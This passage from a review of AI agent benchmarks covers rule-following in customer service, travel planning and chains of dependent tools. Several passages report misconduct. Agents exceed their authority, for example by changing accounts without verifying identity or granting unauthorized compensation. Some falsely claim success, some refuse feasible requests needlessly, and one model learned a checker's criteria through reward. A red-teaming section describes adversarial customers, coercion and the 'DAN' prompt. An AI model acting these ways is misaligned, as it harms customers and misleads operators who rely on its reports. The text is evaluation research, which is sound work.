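That figure is less serious than it sounds, because a customer would hardly notice by far the most common violation, which was sending a message in the same step as a tool call. This happened in 128 of Claude's 140 transcripts. In one detailed example, a customer called Sophia has seven bookings and wants to get rid of accidental duplicates. The agent cancels the right two, but AgentPex marks it down for combining messages with tool calls, for the subjective comment that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. The second lookup comes from a plan that a language model predicted for the task, and the airline policy in the original τ-bench paper doesn't require it.

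Other violations were serious. o4-mini never combined a message with a tool call, but it was the only model that changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. The three models' success rates were all between 37% and 41%, so an operator who looked only at those rates would not have noticed this problem. The severity of a breach matters more than the share of runs with any breach, but neither Cao and colleagues' percentages nor the 83% figure reflects severity.

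An agent can also solve a customer's problem by spending too much, for example on unnecessary compensation. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases "false successes". In its training of food delivery agents, a language model scores every turn against a list of service principles, giving 0 for a violation, 0.5 for partial compliance and 1 for full compliance. A separate penalty applies to costly decisions. τ-bench is less exposed to this problem than a test that measures only customer satisfaction, because issuing a compensation certificate in its airline tasks changes the database, and an agent that does so without authority fails the task.

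### Rules written as code

Cao et al. and Sharma et al. both rely on a language model to recognise a breach. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang et al., 2025) avoids this by stating every rule twice, once in plain language for the agent and once as program code for the grader. The benchmark, later renamed SOPBench, has 663 tasks in five domains: a bank, a library, a healthcare service, an online market and a department of motor vehicles.

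Suppose a user asks an agent to schedule a driving test. The rules require the agent to confirm that the person is at least 16, is eligible for the test and has picked a valid time slot. The benchmark has several versions of this task, each with a different combination of conditions met. The agent should book the test if all three are met and refuse if the time slot is invalid.

For each run, the grader checks whether the conditions held whenever the agent took an action, whether the final database matches the one that the coded rules produce, and whether the agent made the necessary look-ups beforehand. The last check catches lucky guesses, such as when an agent refuses the booking without looking anything up. The final database is correct in that case, so the agent would pass if the grader checked only the end state.

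GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%, and the other five models in the full comparison passed between 31% and 44%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it acts, was tested only on the healthcare tasks because of the expense. It passed 92% of them, compared with GPT-4o's 74%. The most common errors were missing or misplaced steps, which grading only the end state would often not have caught.

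This precision narrows the kinds of rules the test can cover, because a program can check whether a customer is 16 but can't easily check whether an agent described a refund policy fairly. The standard version of the test also has no conversation, since the agent gets the whole request at the start and the user never replies.

### Customers who press for an exception

A benchmark tests a rule about what customers may have only if some customer asks for something the rule forbids. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) counted how often this happens in the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a corrected successor to the earlier versions. They had two language models list the policy rules that the customer's request in each task would violate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found an average of 0.38 such rules per task and GPT-5.4 found 0.60. Even by the higher count, at least 40%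 of the tasks contain no forbidden request.

The researchers also calculated what share of the policy's rules is challenged by at least three tasks. It was 31% according to Claude and 46% according to GPT-5.4, which would fit four and six rules out of 13. An agent could therefore break more than half of the rules without much effect on its airline score. These figures are rough, since the two models disagree considerably about the same 50 tasks. The figures also leave out procedural duties such as verifying identity, which apply even when the customer asks for nothing improper.

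How well a benchmark tests rule-following also depends on how hard the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the rules. According to *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), standard simulators have a "benevolence bias", meaning they are more cooperative than real customers. If the simulated customer accepts the first refusal, the benchmark tests whether the agent knows the rule but not whether it will stick to it when a customer keeps pushing.

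*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cooperative customer with one who tries to exploit the agent for personal gain. Its attack system, CRAFT, uses several language models that know the policy and choose their arguments accordingly. CRAFT got agents to break the rules more often than general-purpose tricks such as emotional manipulation, coercion and the "DAN" prompt, which asks a model to play an AI without restrictions. The paper also introduces τ-break, an adversarial companion to τ-bench.

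*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a way to make existing tasks harder without writing new answer keys. A language model rewrites the customer's instruction so that the customer tries to trick the agent into taking a forbidden action or getting a detail wrong. The method also adds decoy records to the database. The correct actions stay the same, so end-state grading still works, because an agent that gives in leaves the database in the wrong state.

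Li and colleagues report the clearest numbers on user pressure. They added a simulated user to their healthcare tasks and told it to keep pushing for its request using various persuasion tactics. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51% to 26% and GPT-4o mini's from 28% to 17%. The starting rates are higher than the same models' scores on all 130 healthcare tasks, and the percentages are consistent with a subset of about 82 tasks.

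Persuasion may not account for the whole drop, because the pressured agents also had longer conversations. In the comparison runs, the user said nothing after the first request. A comparison with a polite user who keeps talking would separate the two effects. Still, the pressured agents lost between a third and a half of all passes, which is a strong reason to doubt that an agent will score as well with pushy users as with cooperative ones.

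### Tasks that should end with no change

In some tasks, the right response is to change nothing. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues built 96 such tasks for the τ²-Bench shop in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (October 2026). Each has a twin in which the original request is feasible, so an agent that refuses everything does badly on half of the paired tasks.

The 96 blocked tasks fall into three groups of 32. In the "infeasible" group, something necessary is missing, such as the item the customer wants to exchange. In the "ambiguous" group, the customer makes conflicting demands. For instance, one customer wants to modify an item and keep the option of cancelling the order, but the shop's policy forbids cancelling an order after its items have been modified. In the "trap" group, everything looks normal until the agent reads the records and finds, for example, that the order belongs to somebody else.

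Grading only the end state would be a poor test here, since the database is also correct if the agent does nothing or falsely announces that the exchange has gone through. Chen and colleagues therefore require the agent to recognise the obstacle, claim no false success, formally decline before changing any data, and give the correct reason. The agent must make the decision itself, because otherwise it could be credited for a refusal made by the software around it.

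GPT-5.5 met this strict standard on about 41% of 64 blocked tasks in one run and 42% in another. On a separate set of 32, it met the standard on only 8 (25%). It did worst on the traps, correctly declining none of the 11 in that set, even under a looser standard that ignored the reason.

The team then tried to improve the agent without retraining the model. Another copy of GPT-5.5 revised the agent's prompts and surrounding software over eight rounds. When the team selected only for correct refusals, the strict score on the 64 tasks rose from 42% to 61%. On the separate set it stayed at 8 out of 32, and the number of feasible tasks solved fell from 19 to 9. When the team selected for both refusals and completed tasks, the agent again solved 19 feasible tasks, refused none of them needlessly and handled 10 blocked tasks correctly. Each task was run only once, so the two extra successes on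 blocked tasks could easily be chance. If the team had looked only at blocked tasks, the first version would have seemed a clear improvement, at least on the tasks used to select it.

Chen and colleagues also interrupted the agent once, just before it finished, and asked it to reconsider. In the shop, the agent corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was feasible and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones. The request favoured neither answer, unlike the persuasion in Li and colleagues' healthcare test. GPT-5.5 also played the customer and judged whether the agent had recognised the obstacle, so agent, customer and judge may all miss the same problems.

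## How do they test planning under a user's constraints?

A trip request usually has many acceptable answers, so a planning benchmark needs a rule for which ones count as success. TravelPlanner (Xie et al.) accepts any plan that meets every constraint. COMPASS (Qin et al.) also requires the plan to be among the best feasible ones by the user's preference.

Suppose a hiker needs a room for three nights near a national park. It must cost no more than $600 in all, lie within 40 km of the park and have air conditioning. Among the hotels that qualify, the hiker wants the cheapest. The hotels are invented:

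| Hotel | Price for three nights | Distance to park | Air conditioning | Feasible? | Rank by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon Motel | $310 | 55 km | Yes | No, too far | – |
| Dry Creek Inn | $345 | 12 km | No | No | – |
| Mesa Lodge | $390 | 30 km | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Juniper House | $420 | 8 km | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Park View Hotel | $555 | 5 km | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Sunset Cabins | $590 | 20 km | Yes | Yes | 4 |
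| Red Rock Resort | $640 | 2 km | Yes | No, too expensive | – |

TravelPlanner treats all four feasible hotels as equally good, so an agent that recommended the Park View would pass, although the hiker would pay $165 more than at Mesa Lodge. COMPASS requires the agent to find Mesa Lodge or an option nearly as good.

The two standards differ less as the budget shrinks. With a limit of $400, Mesa Lodge would be the only feasible hotel and therefore also the optimal one. This matters for TravelPlanner because its budgets are fairly tight. Xie and colleagues paid 20 graduate students to write a reference plan for each request, which took about 12 minutes per plan. They then used the cost of that plan to reset the budget, since the original might have been too generous. A TravelPlanner agent therefore has to look for cheap options even though nobody asks it for the cheapest trip.

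### TravelPlanner's thirteen checks

TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests, with 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They fall into nine groups by trip length and number of constraints. Three-day trips go to one city, five-day trips to two and seven-day trips to three. Easy requests are for one traveller with a budget. Medium requests are for two to eight people and add one more constraint, and hard requests add three. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hard request, in which two people want to spend a week in three Texan cities on $5,000. They want rooms where they can smoke and don't have to share, and they would rather not fly.

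The agent writes its plan as ordinary text. GPT-4-Turbo then extracts the transport, restaurants, attractions and accommodation into a fixed format, and a script runs up to thirteen checks on the result. Eight test "commonsense" constraints, which the request doesn't mention. The other five test "hard" constraints, which apply only if the user's request contains them.

In TravelPlanner, a language model reformats the plan and a script judges it, so it's not quite accurate for Qin and colleagues to list it among the benchmarks that use a language model as a judge. But as *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the score still depends on the reformatting, so a mistake there could make a good plan fail.

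Xie and colleagues run the test in two modes. In the two-stage mode, the agent collects information with its tools and then writes the plan. In the sole-planning mode, it makes no tool calls. The prompt already contains the destination cities and all the necessary information, so the agent only has to plan. These were GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates on the hard requests in the test set:

| Check | Two-stage | Sole-planning |
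|---|---|---|
| **Commonsense constraints** | | |
| Everything in the plan exists in the database | 33.9% | 79.3% |
| No key information is missing | 58.0% | 96.2% |
| Each day's activities are in that day's city | 68.3% | 82.4% |
| The route between cities is reasonable | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| No restaurant appears twice | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| No attraction appears twice | 94.0% | 100% |
| Means of transport don't conflict, such as flying and driving one's own car | 83.1% | 87.5% |
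| Each stay is as long as the accommodation's minimum | 51.1% | 30.1% |
| **Hard constraints** | | |
| Budget | 4.4% | 25.1% |
| Room rules, such as smoking or pets | 11.3% | 43.6% |
| Cuisine | 11.4% | 46.7% |
| Room type | 13.8% | 56.7% |
| Transport, such as no flights | 18.6% | 77.5% |

In the two-stage mode, many failures began with too little searching. On three-day trips, GPT-4-Turbo noted down an average of 0.7 flight searches, while the reference plans needed two. It then invented the missing details or left them out. Giving it the information solved much of this problem, but three quarters of its plans for hard requests still broke the budget, and 70% broke a minimum stay. (The minimum-stay rate was actually higher with tools, possibly because a plan without a real hotel has no minimum to break.)

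Both constraints depend on the whole plan. A hotel with a three-night minimum is suitable only if the traveller stays in that city for at least three nights, and a cheap flight on the first day doesn't keep the trip within budget if the later hotels are too expensive. An agent that chooses one item at a time can't tell whether a choice is acceptable until it has made the others.

### Micro and macro pass rates

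For each group of constraints, Xie and colleagues report two rates:

micro pass rate = checks passed across all plans / checks applied across all plans

macro pass rate = plans that pass every check / all plans

If an agent writes ten plans and each breaks exactly one of the eight commonsense constraints, the plans pass 70 of 80 checks. The micro rate is 87.5%, but the macro rate is 0% because no plan passes all eight. If instead one plan breaks all eight constraints, another breaks two and the remaining eight plans break none, the micro rate is still 87.5% but the macro rate is 80%. The macro rate is closer to what a traveller cares about, since a plan that leaves them without a bed for one night isn't much use even if it meets the other seven constraints.

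In the original experiments, Xie and colleagues included a simple program that searches greedily for low cost without a language model. On the test set, it passed 72% of the commonsense checks, but none of its plans passed all eight. It met all of the user's own demands in 31.8% of its plans, while the best language model did so in 23.1%, even with all the information supplied.

In the sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.6% of the individual commonsense checks (the micro rate), but 15.2% of its plans passed all eight (the macro rate). Xie and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that agents fail to consider several constraints together. They may be right, but the gap isn't good evidence for it. A planner that had an 80.6% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would pass all eight about 18% of the time (0.806^8). Having eight chances to fail therefore explains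 most of the gap.

TravelPlanner's main metric, the final pass rate, is the share of requests for which the agent delivers a plan that meets every commonsense and hard constraint.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate with tools was 0.6%, or six of the 1,000 test requests. The four other models passed none. When GPT-4-Turbo was given the information, in the sole-planning mode, it passed 4.4%. These figures are now out of date. In October 2024, *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues) reported that OpenAI's o1 passed 15.6% in the same mode on the validation set.

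Scores have since risen much further, but mostly for systems that aren't plain agents. Wu and colleagues trained small models specifically for the task. Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, trained a model to act as a coordinator and as several planners, each responsible for one day of the trip. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the checker's messages about its plans, which it can use to improve.

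| System | Kind of system | Requests | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | Plain agent with tools | 1,000 test | 11.8% |
| ATLAS with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several cooperating agents, not trained for the task | 1,000 test | 35.0% |
| HiMAP-Travel with Qwen3-8B | Trained coordinator and day planners | 1,000 test | 52.65% |
| Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model | Single trained agent | 1,000 test | 62.8% |
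| Qwen3-4B with checker feedback | Information supplied, plans checked along the way | 50 validation | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with checker feedback | Information supplied, plans checked along the way | 50 validation | 90% |

The right comparison for GPT-4-Turbo's 0.6% is Kimi-K2.5's score, which is almost twenty times as high, though the agent still failed nearly nine requests in ten. Wu and colleagues published the figure in March 2026, so it doesn't show what the strongest models can do at the end of the year. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is newer, but it scored 90% on a much easier test with only 50 requests.

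The ATLAS score is from Bui and colleagues' comparison table, which has evidently swapped two of ATLAS's validation results. The table gives a commonsense micro rate of 48.33% and a macro rate of 88.54%. Every plan faces the same eight commonsense checks, so the share of plans that pass all of them (macro) can't be larger than the share of checks passed (micro).

Training greatly improved Wu and colleagues' model, which initially passed 0.1% of the test requests. The team first had it imitate 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model, which raised its score to 19.7%. They then raised the score to 62.8% using reinforcement learning on about 1,000 new requests. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Even their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did about three times as well as Kimi-K2.5.

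The reward in this training was the sum of TravelPlanner's own micro, macro and final scores, so the model was learning to satisfy the benchmark's checker, and only part of what it learned is likely to be useful elsewhere. Its average accuracy on seven question-answering tests fell from 41.9% after the imitation stage to 36.7% after reinforcement learning, which was still twice its accuracy before any training. Wu and colleagues think the model had adapted too closely to TravelPlanner's format. A less detailed reward avoided this drop but gave a slightly lower TravelPlanner score of 58.9%.

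In HiMAP-Travel, Bui and colleagues instead give part of the work to an ordinary program, which tracks the total cost and the places already chosen, and rejects any choice that would exceed the budget or repeat a restaurant. Without this program, the system's validation score fell from 52.78% to 43.2%. The benefit was greatest late in the trip. On five-day trips, a trained agent that planned the days in sequence was within budget 98% of the time on the first day but only 42% on the fifth, while HiMAP-Travel was still within budget 91% of the time on the fifth.

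Bui and colleagues suggest that the agent pays less attention to the budget as search results pile up in its context. The 2024 study that tested o1, by Xie and colleagues, offers some support. They blanked out the user's request and measured how much this changed the probability of each part of the plan. The request influenced the later parts less than the earlier ones.

Other systems don't rely on the language model to plan. The model translates the request into formal constraints, and a solver, a program that searches systematically for a solution, finds a plan that meets them. On TravelPlanner, such systems score well above language models working alone, according to Qi and colleagues. This may be the best approach for somebody who wants a trip, but a high score then shows that the model translated the request correctly and the solver found a valid plan, which is little evidence of the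 model's own ability to plan.

In the experiment with checker feedback, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified all of the user's stated constraints at similar rates, 84% and 86%, but their final pass rates were 16% and 90%. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, usually identified the constraints but failed to produce a plan that met them.

### Rules that nobody states

A plain agent can fail TravelPlanner without breaking any rule it was given. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people have different ideas of common sense and that they based the eight commonsense constraints on their own consensus. At least one, a hotel's minimum stay, isn't really common sense because the agent has to look it up.

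Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents*, call two of the rules odd. A plan fails if the traveller eats at the same restaurant twice or has a meal at an airport, though real travellers do both. The checker rejects airport meals because it treats the airport as an invented place.

To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran their system, a team of GPT-4 agents, on 308 of the test requests, all for three-day trips, with and without a hint about these rules. Without the hint, the system passed 22.4%. With it, they report 42.68%, but this seems to be the rate for the hard requests alone. The paper's breakdown by difficulty implies 124 passes out of 308, or 40.3%. Bui and colleagues later compared their system's 52.65% with the 42.68%, although their system had no such hint and had to plan the longer trips too.

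The hint nearly doubled the score, which suggests that almost half of the successes depended on knowing the checker's unusual rules. But on 60 validation requests, 20 passed with the hint and 19 without it. The team had tuned its prompts on the validation set, so the prompt without the hint may already have been adapted to those requests. The hint probably does help, but how much is uncertain.

TravelPlanner's official rules forbid giving agents the evaluation criteria, so scores obtained that way can't go on its leaderboard. But a model trained with the checker's scores as its reward can learn the same criteria by trial and error. After Wu and colleagues trained their model, 87.4% of its plans met all eight commonsense constraints and 66.5% met all the user's demands. The plain version of GPT-4-Turbo, in the sole-planning mode, met the user's demands more often (23.1%) than the commonsense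 constraints (15.2%). Part of the difference between a trained model and a plain agent therefore comes from the trained model having learned the test's criteria.

Newer benchmarks still have this problem. TREK (Qi and colleagues, July 2026) grades entirely by fixed rules, with no language model. Of its 800 tasks, 267 are impossible, and for these the agent should explain why. Users belong to types, such as people travelling with children, and a table hidden from the agent lists the facilities each type needs. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 agents, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, while the median was 6.6%.

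GPT-5.6 met the unstated needs in 46.3% of the tasks that had any, but met each of the other requirements at least 86.7% of the time. Its overall score therefore depends mainly on whether it guesses which facilities the benchmark's builders consider necessary. Qi and colleagues report that every task has a reference plan, checked by people, that earns full marks, so full marks are possible. But a careful travel agent who hadn't seen the list of required facilities might not get them.

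### Constraints that arrive later

TravelPlanner's user states every constraint in the first message. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) takes 120 of its validation requests and presents the same constraints all at once, with one held back for a second turn, or with two held back for a second and a third turn. The model has to revise its plan whenever a new constraint arrives. There are no tools because all the information is in the prompt, and no simulated user because the turns are fixed in advance. Later turns only add constraints, whereas TRIP-Bench's simulated users may change or withdraw them.

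The order made a clear difference to whether the final plan stayed within budget:

| When the budget appears | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Together with all other constraints | 52% | 44% |
| Last, in the second turn | 63% | 67% |
| In the first turn, with another constraint added in the second | 47% | 45% |

When the new constraint concerned a single item, such as the room type, both models' plans went from within budget to over budget more often than the reverse. How often the plans met the single-item constraints hardly depended on the order in which the constraints were introduced.

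Oh and colleagues also conclude that single-turn performance does not reliably predict performance over several turns, because GPT-4o did better than Llama when given all the constraints at once, but Llama did better over two turns. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence for a general claim.

The effect of order may also be smaller for better systems. Bui and colleagues tested HiMAP-Travel on multi-turn requests based on Flex-TravelPlanner. The system got the whole plan right for 37.5% of the three-turn requests when the constraint on the whole trip (the budget or the number of people) came last, and for 37.3% when it came before a single-item constraint. The number of turns seemed to matter more, as the system got 44.3% of the two-turn requests right.

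Flex-TravelPlanner also has 134 requests in which the second message adds a wish that conflicts with the budget. For example, the user would like to eat a certain cuisine several times "if possible", but the budget is too low. The model should keep to the budget and give up the extra meals. GPT-4o broke the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. The test is still useful because the model must distinguish a constraint from a preference, which an agent has to do before it can look for the best plan.

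When a user's demands can't all be met, an agent needs an acceptable way to say so. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark with 153 conversations and 570 user turns, lets the agent respond to each message with a plan, a request for clarification or a statement that no solution exists.

### The best trip in the database

COMPASS treats a trip as a problem of constrained optimisation, which means finding the best option that meets a set of conditions. (Qin and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 under a new title, and several unrelated benchmarks are also called COMPASS.) In their notation, the agent has to

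minimise f(x)

subject to g_i(x) = c_i for i = 1, …, n

and h_j(x) ≥ d_j for j = 1, …, m

Here x is a possible plan, f is what the user wants to keep low, and each g or h is a property that a constraint refers to. For the hiker, x is a hotel and f(x) is its price. Air conditioning is a g constraint because its value must equal "yes". The limits on price and distance become h constraints when both sides are multiplied by −1, so a price of at most $600 becomes −price(x) ≥ −600. If the user wants a high review score instead of a low price, f is the negative of the review score.

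In 154 of the 281 tasks, the user wants the best value of a single number, usually the lowest price. In the other 127, the user has a list of optional wishes, such as a gym or a direct flight, and wants as many met as possible. The tasks also have three levels of difficulty. In the 142 Level I tasks, the agent only has to find a hotel. The 69 Level II tasks add a return flight, and the 70 Level III tasks add a park permit that restricts the possible dates.

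To compute the answer key, Qin and colleagues' program goes through every place and date that the request allows. The number of feasible plans it finds varies enormously between tasks:

| Task | Level | What the user wants | Feasible plans | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six nights near Death Valley, any time in August | I | Lowest price | 51 | $1,062.60 |
| Five nights near Grand Teton on fixed dates | I | As many as possible of 8 wishes | 103 | 6 wishes met |
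| New York to Yosemite for four days in August | II | Lowest total cost | 1,800 | $1,160.50 |
| Los Angeles to Arches with a guided tour, for two | III | As many as possible of 7 wishes | 19,589 | 5 wishes met |

Qin and colleagues grade the last plan the agent proposes. The feasibility rate is the share of tasks in which this plan meets every constraint. The optimality rate is the share in which it also ranks in the top 5% or 10% of feasible plans. They count a task as a success only if the plan meets both conditions.

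This kind of percentage measures rank, so it doesn't show how much worse a plan is than the best one. In the Death Valley task, the top 5% contains only two plans, while in the Arches task it contains 979. With seven wishes on the list, a plan can get only eight different scores, so thousands of the Arches plans must be tied, and an agent's result can depend on how the grader ranks ties.

### The gap between feasible and optimal

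The commercial models that Qin and colleagues tested found a feasible plan in 70% to 90% of tasks, but a plan near the top of the ranking in only 20% to 60%. The body of the paper gives the second range as 20% to 50%, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 57% on the top-10% measure. The models probably didn't misunderstand the goal, since the users explicitly ask for the cheapest trip or the most amenities.

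Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, has the most detailed results because the team ran it on the whole benchmark five times. On average, it found a feasible plan in 68% of tasks. Its plan ranked in the top 20% for 53% of tasks, the top 10% for 40% and the top 5% for 34%. The top 10% and top 5% figures varied by about one percentage point between runs.

Half of Claude Sonnet 4's feasible plans were in the top 5%, compared with about one in twenty if it had picked feasible plans at random. The model was clearly optimising, often successfully, but in the other half of its feasible plans it missed much better options. Qin and colleagues describe agents as settling for merely acceptable plans, which seems to understate how much this model optimised.

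Harder tasks affected strong and weak models differently. The open Qwen3 models often failed to find any feasible plan from Level II onwards. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still found feasible plans at Level II, but their scores fell, mainly because those plans were further from the best one. A test that measured only feasibility would therefore miss much of the difficulty the stronger models had. Most tasks have seven or eight constraints. With more than seven, most models met all of them much less often, though GPT-5 and the Claude models held up well.

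### Search effort and code

The strongest models make few faulty tool calls, so Qin and colleagues examined whether the gap came from how thoroughly the agents searched. For each run, they counted the different valid tool calls, which they call search effort, and the different bookable offers these calls returned. Better models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 made more of these calls and found more offers than weak ones such as Qwen3-8B.

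This makes sense, because an agent can't recommend an offer it hasn't seen. But the comparison doesn't prove that more searching would close the gap, since the better models probably also make better use of what they find. Within a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the optimality rate however went down in the rare cases where it made more than 30 different calls. Qin and colleagues infer that it had trouble handling so much information. Another possible reason is that tasks that call for many searches are harder.

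Two conversations about the same request show how an agent can search well or badly. A member of the team played a user who wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone in August 2025 and asked the agents to explain their approach. GPT-5 assumed that midweek flights would be cheaper and tried departures between Tuesday and Friday in early, middle and late August. Midweek trips are cheaper on average in the database. Claude Sonnet 4 tried 5 and 12 August without giving a reason and combined a flight and a hotel whose dates didn't match. These are single examples, but they show that an agent can search well without checking every option.

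Alternatively, the agent can search with a program. A seven-day stay in August can begin on any of 25 dates. An agent that makes its tool calls one at a time has to request each date separately and keep the results in its context. If the agent can instead run Python scripts that call the same tools, it can loop through all 25 dates and print only the cheapest offers.

When Qin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 this ability, its top-10% optimality rate rose from 57% to 66%. The agent with code often searched a lot, and its optimality rate stayed high in those runs. This supports the view that handling the results was part of the problem, because scripts can compare offers that the model would otherwise have to read and compare itself.

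The benchmark's builders computed the answer key in much the same way as such a script would. The agent still has to learn the user's constraints from the conversation and work out what the tools return before it can write a useful script. Even with code, it missed the top 10% in a third of tasks. COMPASS also makes the programming fairly easy, because its tools return clean, structured data. Qin and colleagues expect code to be much harder to use on real websites, where the same information comes in many formats.

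## How do they test tools that depend on one another?

A set of tools can be hard to use because it is large or because the tools depend on one another, and it can have either property without the other. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated phone assistant with 34 tools, whose test cases take 3.8 tool calls on average. The paper compares it with ToolEval, an older benchmark that has 3,917 tools but averages fewer than 1.5 calls per case, which gives few opportunities for one call to depend on another.

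Lu and colleagues also tested how extra tools affect an agent by running their scenarios both with no unnecessary tools and with all 34 tools available. With all 34, GPT-4o's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 75.1 to 72.6. Claude 3 Sonnet lost 8.4 points, but no other commercial model lost more than four.

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) describes the opposite experiment, which keeps the number of necessary functions at ten and varies the depth of their dependencies. GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at a depth of 1, where all the functions connect to a single one, but less than 30% of the time at depths between 4 and 8. It did slightly better at depths 8 and 9, where the functions form a single line, than at depths 5 to 7, which the paper attributes to the agent having fewer decisions at each step when there are no branches. The two experiments used different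 models and tasks, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but depth had a far larger effect than extra tools.

### Three kinds of dependency

In result passing, one call returns a value that another call needs as an argument, such as Nora Lind's customer number. This kind of dependency is easy to notice because a tool's description lists the arguments it needs. If the agent invents a customer number, the tool normally returns an error.

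With a state dependency, one tool works only after another has changed a setting. In ToolSandbox, for example, the phone can't send a text message while its cellular service is off. The agent doesn't have to state whether the service is on when it calls the messaging tool, so it may discover the problem only when the call fails.

A restricting choice is a call that succeeds but limits what later calls can do. In τ²-Bench's shop, for example, modifying the items in a pending order rules out any later change or cancellation. Suppose a customer wants a shirt in another size and also wants the order sent to a new address. The agent must change the address first, because if it starts with the shirt, the parcel will go to the old address. The policy warns of this, but the tool reports an error only when the agent tries to change the address after the shirt.

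Shen and colleagues don't separate these kinds in their definition of tool interdependency, so a tick in their table doesn't show which one a benchmark tests. This explains an apparent contradiction about τ-bench. Shen and colleagues, the *VitaBench* team and Singh and colleagues all credit it with dependency between tools, but Lu and colleagues don't credit it with state dependency. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that its tools change the database, but argue that it doesn't study what happens when one tool works only after another has changed a setting.

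### From the permit to the flight to the hotel

In COMPASS, tools depend on one another through result passing and restricted choices, but hardly ever through state, since nearly all of them only look things up. The longest chains are in the Level III tasks, where the trip includes a park permit or guided tour.

In one of these tasks, two people want to travel from Los Angeles to Arches National Park in Utah for four days in August 2025, avoiding weekends. They also want a guided tour of a rock formation called the Fiery Furnace. The agent first has to list the park's permits and tours, because the tool that searches for available dates needs the tour's exact name. It then needs the code of an airport near the park before it can search for flights. Both are cases of result passing, and an agent that skips a step will probably get an error.

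The dates are harder. August 2025 has eight four-day periods that avoid the weekend, one from Monday to Thursday and one from Tuesday to Friday in each of four weeks. If the agent picks the tour on Wednesday 6 August, only two remain, 4–7 August and 5–8 August. Once it picks a flight for one of them, the hotel dates are fixed too. In Qin and colleagues' optimal plan, the travellers fly out on the afternoon of 4 August, take the tour on 6 August and fly home on the morning of 7 August. They spend the three nights in a hotel in Moab.

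An agent could also start with the cheapest flight, perhaps for 12–15 August, then find that no tour is available that week and have to search for flights again. If it instead combined the original flight with the tour on 6 August, the plan would be useless, even though every search had worked. Claude Sonnet 4 made this type of mistake in the Yellowstone conversation, where its hotel and flight dates didn't match. The agent must run a validation tool before recommending a hotel or flight, but that tool only confirms that the offer's ID is valid.

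### How small error rates add up

If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then:

chance that every step succeeds = p^n

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

The longest TRIP-Bench dialogues involve 150 tool calls. An agent that gets each call right 99% of the time would make all 150 without a mistake in 22% of cases.

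This calculation underestimates the chance of success when the agent can correct its mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five, only 1% of steps remain wrong, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 90%. How much it can repair depends on the kind of dependency. If a setting is missing, the agent gets an error message showing what to fix, but it gets no error message if it chooses a bad flight.

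Several failed steps can also share one cause. An agent that misreads August as September may make five wrong searches in a row because of that single mistake. For a given average success rate per step, more runs finish without any failures when failures cluster in this way.

In other cases the formula overestimates success, because later steps may be harder than the ones used to estimate p, or earlier steps may make later ones harder. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's earlier responses bias its later ones. A model that has just called a tool tends to call one again, even when the user's next message needs only an ordinary answer.

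### Valid calls don't guarantee a good trip

Qin and colleagues counted faulty tool calls in COMPASS. A call was faulty if it named a tool that doesn't exist, used a parameter that doesn't exist or has the wrong type, or contained a value that made the tool fail. In their table, the Claude 4.6 models had error rates between 0.1% and 0.5%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both near 1.5%. The table therefore supports their claim that frontier models made such errors in less than 1% of calls only for the Claude 4.6 models.

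The discrepancy doesn't affect the main conclusion that an agent can make valid calls and still plan a poor trip. The last column below gives each agent's top-5% optimality rate, first with users who trust its recommendations and then with users who ask it to double-check them.

| Agent | Faulty calls | Plan in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.45% | 55.6% and 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.58% | 31.5% and 34.5% |
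| Qwen3-14B | 5.60% | 16.7% and 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.85% | 18.1% and 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.03% | 15.3% and 14.6% |

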